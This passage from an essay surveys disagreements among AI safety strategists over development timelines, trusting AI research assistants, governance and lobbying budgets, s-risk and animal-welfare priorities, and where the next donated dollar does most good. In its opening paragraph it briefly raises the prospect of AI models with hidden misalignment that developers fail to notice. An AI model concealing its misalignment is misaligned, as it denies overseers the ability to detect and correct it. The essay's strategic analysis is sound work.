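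They also differ on how many attempts developers will get. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit alignment work because current methods seemed sufficient, argues that AI improves smoothly and that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, so developers can fail many times and learn from it. If each generation of models gives them a 30 percent chance of fixing the decisive flaw, five generations give them an 83 percent chance. But this requires them to notice and survive each failure, and they might not notice hidden misalignment.

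Strategists' views also depend on how much time they think is left. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate AI research within about two years, which leaves few generations of models to learn from. Coefficient Giving has set up a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other teams hedge across longer timelines. The team's leader thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer.

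### How much to expect from AI assistants

Leike, like Carlsmith, wants developers to build an AI system they can trust to do alignment research. He thinks they then wouldn't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Such a system would be at about human level, so its overseers could still follow its work. He considers it "in sight". Where it lacks good judgement, he suggests letting it try far more ideas than a person would and then repeating the most interesting experiments.

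He cites an informal poll from late 2025 in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants. That implies the assistants were raising output per person by about 11 to 33 percent, which is useful but far from replacing researchers. The assistants have improved a lot since then.

A commenter objected that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. All research involves many small judgements, such as which results to plot and which patterns deserve attention, so people cannot isolate the doubtful parts and check only those. Leike's suggestion of repeating experiments would catch results that were due to chance, but not a bias that every copy shares. Someone who takes this objection seriously has more reason to want extra time.

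Evidence could narrow this disagreement. Kokotajlo is far more pessimistic than Leike, but his AI Futures Project recommends Leike's blog because Leike is one of the people who will judge whether the technical problems have been solved.

### What governance can achieve, and which problem is the bottleneck

Dickens and Soares both favour governance without expecting it to succeed, because they expect so little from the alternatives. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens puts the chance of doom at around 50 percent, predicts that a campaign to pause AI will fail, and supports one anyway as the least bad option. Dickens expects milder regulation to fail too, but still wants some of it, such as monitoring of large computers, which would make a later shutdown easier. Soares's organisation wants governments to build an "off switch" for frontier AI, although their response to the pandemic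 left him with little faith in them.

Karnofsky expected more from modest measures. Companies can exploit a vague standard, but breaking it still risks bad publicity and unhappy staff. He also thought people were wrong to treat a treaty as the only route to international rules, since the United States has often imposed rules on other countries without one.

There is better evidence that few people have lobbied for AI safety than that such lobbying would work. According to *stop donating to AI safety research*, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on lobbying the American federal government in 2025, while the biggest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000. Counting political groups narrows the gap, since Anthropic alone gave $20 million to one that supports AI safety regulation. A reader suggested that pessimism about policy is self-fulfilling, because people who think it hopeless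 do not fund it. That may be partly true, but because the industry spends so much, a small increase in spending on safety lobbying might achieve nothing.

The essay's case depends on adoption being the bottleneck. It argues that without laws, companies can ignore any safety method that slows them down or costs them money. Leike's account of what remains unsolved and Coefficient Giving's $160 million for rigorous alignment research both suggest that oversight is the bottleneck. If both are necessary, each camp may be right that its own work is indispensable, and they may still disagree about which should get the next grant.

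The summit's view that talent is the constraint also may not hold for advocacy. In a reply to the essay, Dickens wrote that nearly all the advocacy charities under discussion were short of money because most large funders avoid them. Another reader, who had five or six years of lobbying experience and good contacts in the British government, wanted to move into AI safety but could find almost no jobs to apply for. Research organisations may lack people while advocacy organisations lack the money to hire them, a difference that an average across the whole field would hide.

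Even funders who like advocacy limit what they will support. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits and off-switches for AI. But Manifund reports that the company running the fund's grant rounds declined to process some applications its evaluators had recommended this year, and that the company says it will not recommend work likely to inflame public debate.

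### Disputes about values

Strategists would still disagree about some priorities even if they had perfect forecasts. In 2026, the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) asked whether work on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, was more important at the margin than work on existential risks. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that a panel of 14 researchers leaned towards yes, at +1.2 on a scale from −5 to +5, while readers of the EA Forum leaned equally far towards no. A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 worked mainly on animals or digital minds, so the panel does not represent alignment researchers in general. The results still show how much priorities can differ when people care about different victims.

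Poll respondents also split sharply over whether AI safety neglects non-human suffering, though the dispute was partly about what "neglects" means. Those who agreed tended to compare the attention such suffering gets with the amount at stake, while those who disagreed compared it with what most people think, so both views can be true.

Strategists also disagree because they accept different levels of risk. Kokotajlo would go ahead with Plan A despite a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, because he considers every alternative worse. Someone who agreed with that number might still refuse to endorse any plan that ends in superintelligence at those odds. Strategists disagree in a similar way about working for AI companies. Karnofsky judges the choice by its consequences, and notes that one worried person staying away would barely slow the industry. That argument will not persuade anyone who thinks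 it is wrong to help build something so dangerous, whatever others do.

Shared investments have an advantage when people's values differ. A better deception test is of little use to someone whose main fear is an obedient AI that serves people and ignores animals. Extra time helps with both deception and the neglect of animals, which Dickens gives as one reason for donating to pause campaigns rather than to groups working on AI and animals. Extra time does not help every cause equally, but far more people can support efforts to gain it than can support any one technical project.

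### The next dollar and the whole budget

Many apparent disagreements about priorities concern the ideal budget, which no single funder controls. Suppose the field spends $1 billion, with 80 percent going to technical research and 20 percent to governance. One strategist thinks technical research should get 60 percent and another thinks it should get 40. They disagree about which matters more, but both would give the next dollar to governance. They would keep agreeing until governance had received another $333 million.

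This disagreement depends heavily on how the field's money is actually divided. About 55 percent of the field's staff do technical work, by the estimates. If technical work also received that share of the money, the first strategist would give the next dollar to research and the second to governance, so they would disagree again. Better accounts of who funds what could settle some of these arguments with less effort than another debate about the chance of doom.

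In a note to its poll on s-risks, CaML asked respondents where the next dollar was best spent, not which area was more important overall. The panel and the readers still disagreed, so at least in that case, the dispute did not come only from confusing the two questions.

Dickens uses the same distinction to choose where to donate. If an AI aligned with humans has an 80 percent chance of also being good for animals, Dickens considers the remaining 20 percent risk a smaller problem than misalignment. But work on that risk gets much less than 20 percent as much money as work on misalignment, so a dollar might do more good there. Dickens ended up favouring pause advocacy because it looked at least as neglected. The answer therefore depends a lot on which neglected options someone compares.

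The best choice can also depend on a funder's legal position, much as it depends on a worker's skills. In the United States, ordinary charities can do little lobbying, and most private foundations cannot easily fund groups that do more. Individuals can fund those groups, but they lose the tax deduction. In an example from the essay on research donations, a donor with an income of $5 million could give $1 million to a research charity or about $659,000 to a lobbying group at the same personal cost. Lobbying would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. A private foundation might reasonably fund research while its founder gives personal money to lobbying groups.

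The next dollar is also worth more in some years than in others. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, reasoned in December 2025 that if Anthropic's staff were about to give heavily to the same charities, other donors should give sooner. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and expand. The case for giving early is much weaker for groups that campaign against the AI companies. They will probably receive little of the new wealth, so a donor with no ties to the industry may matter as much to them in 2028 as now.
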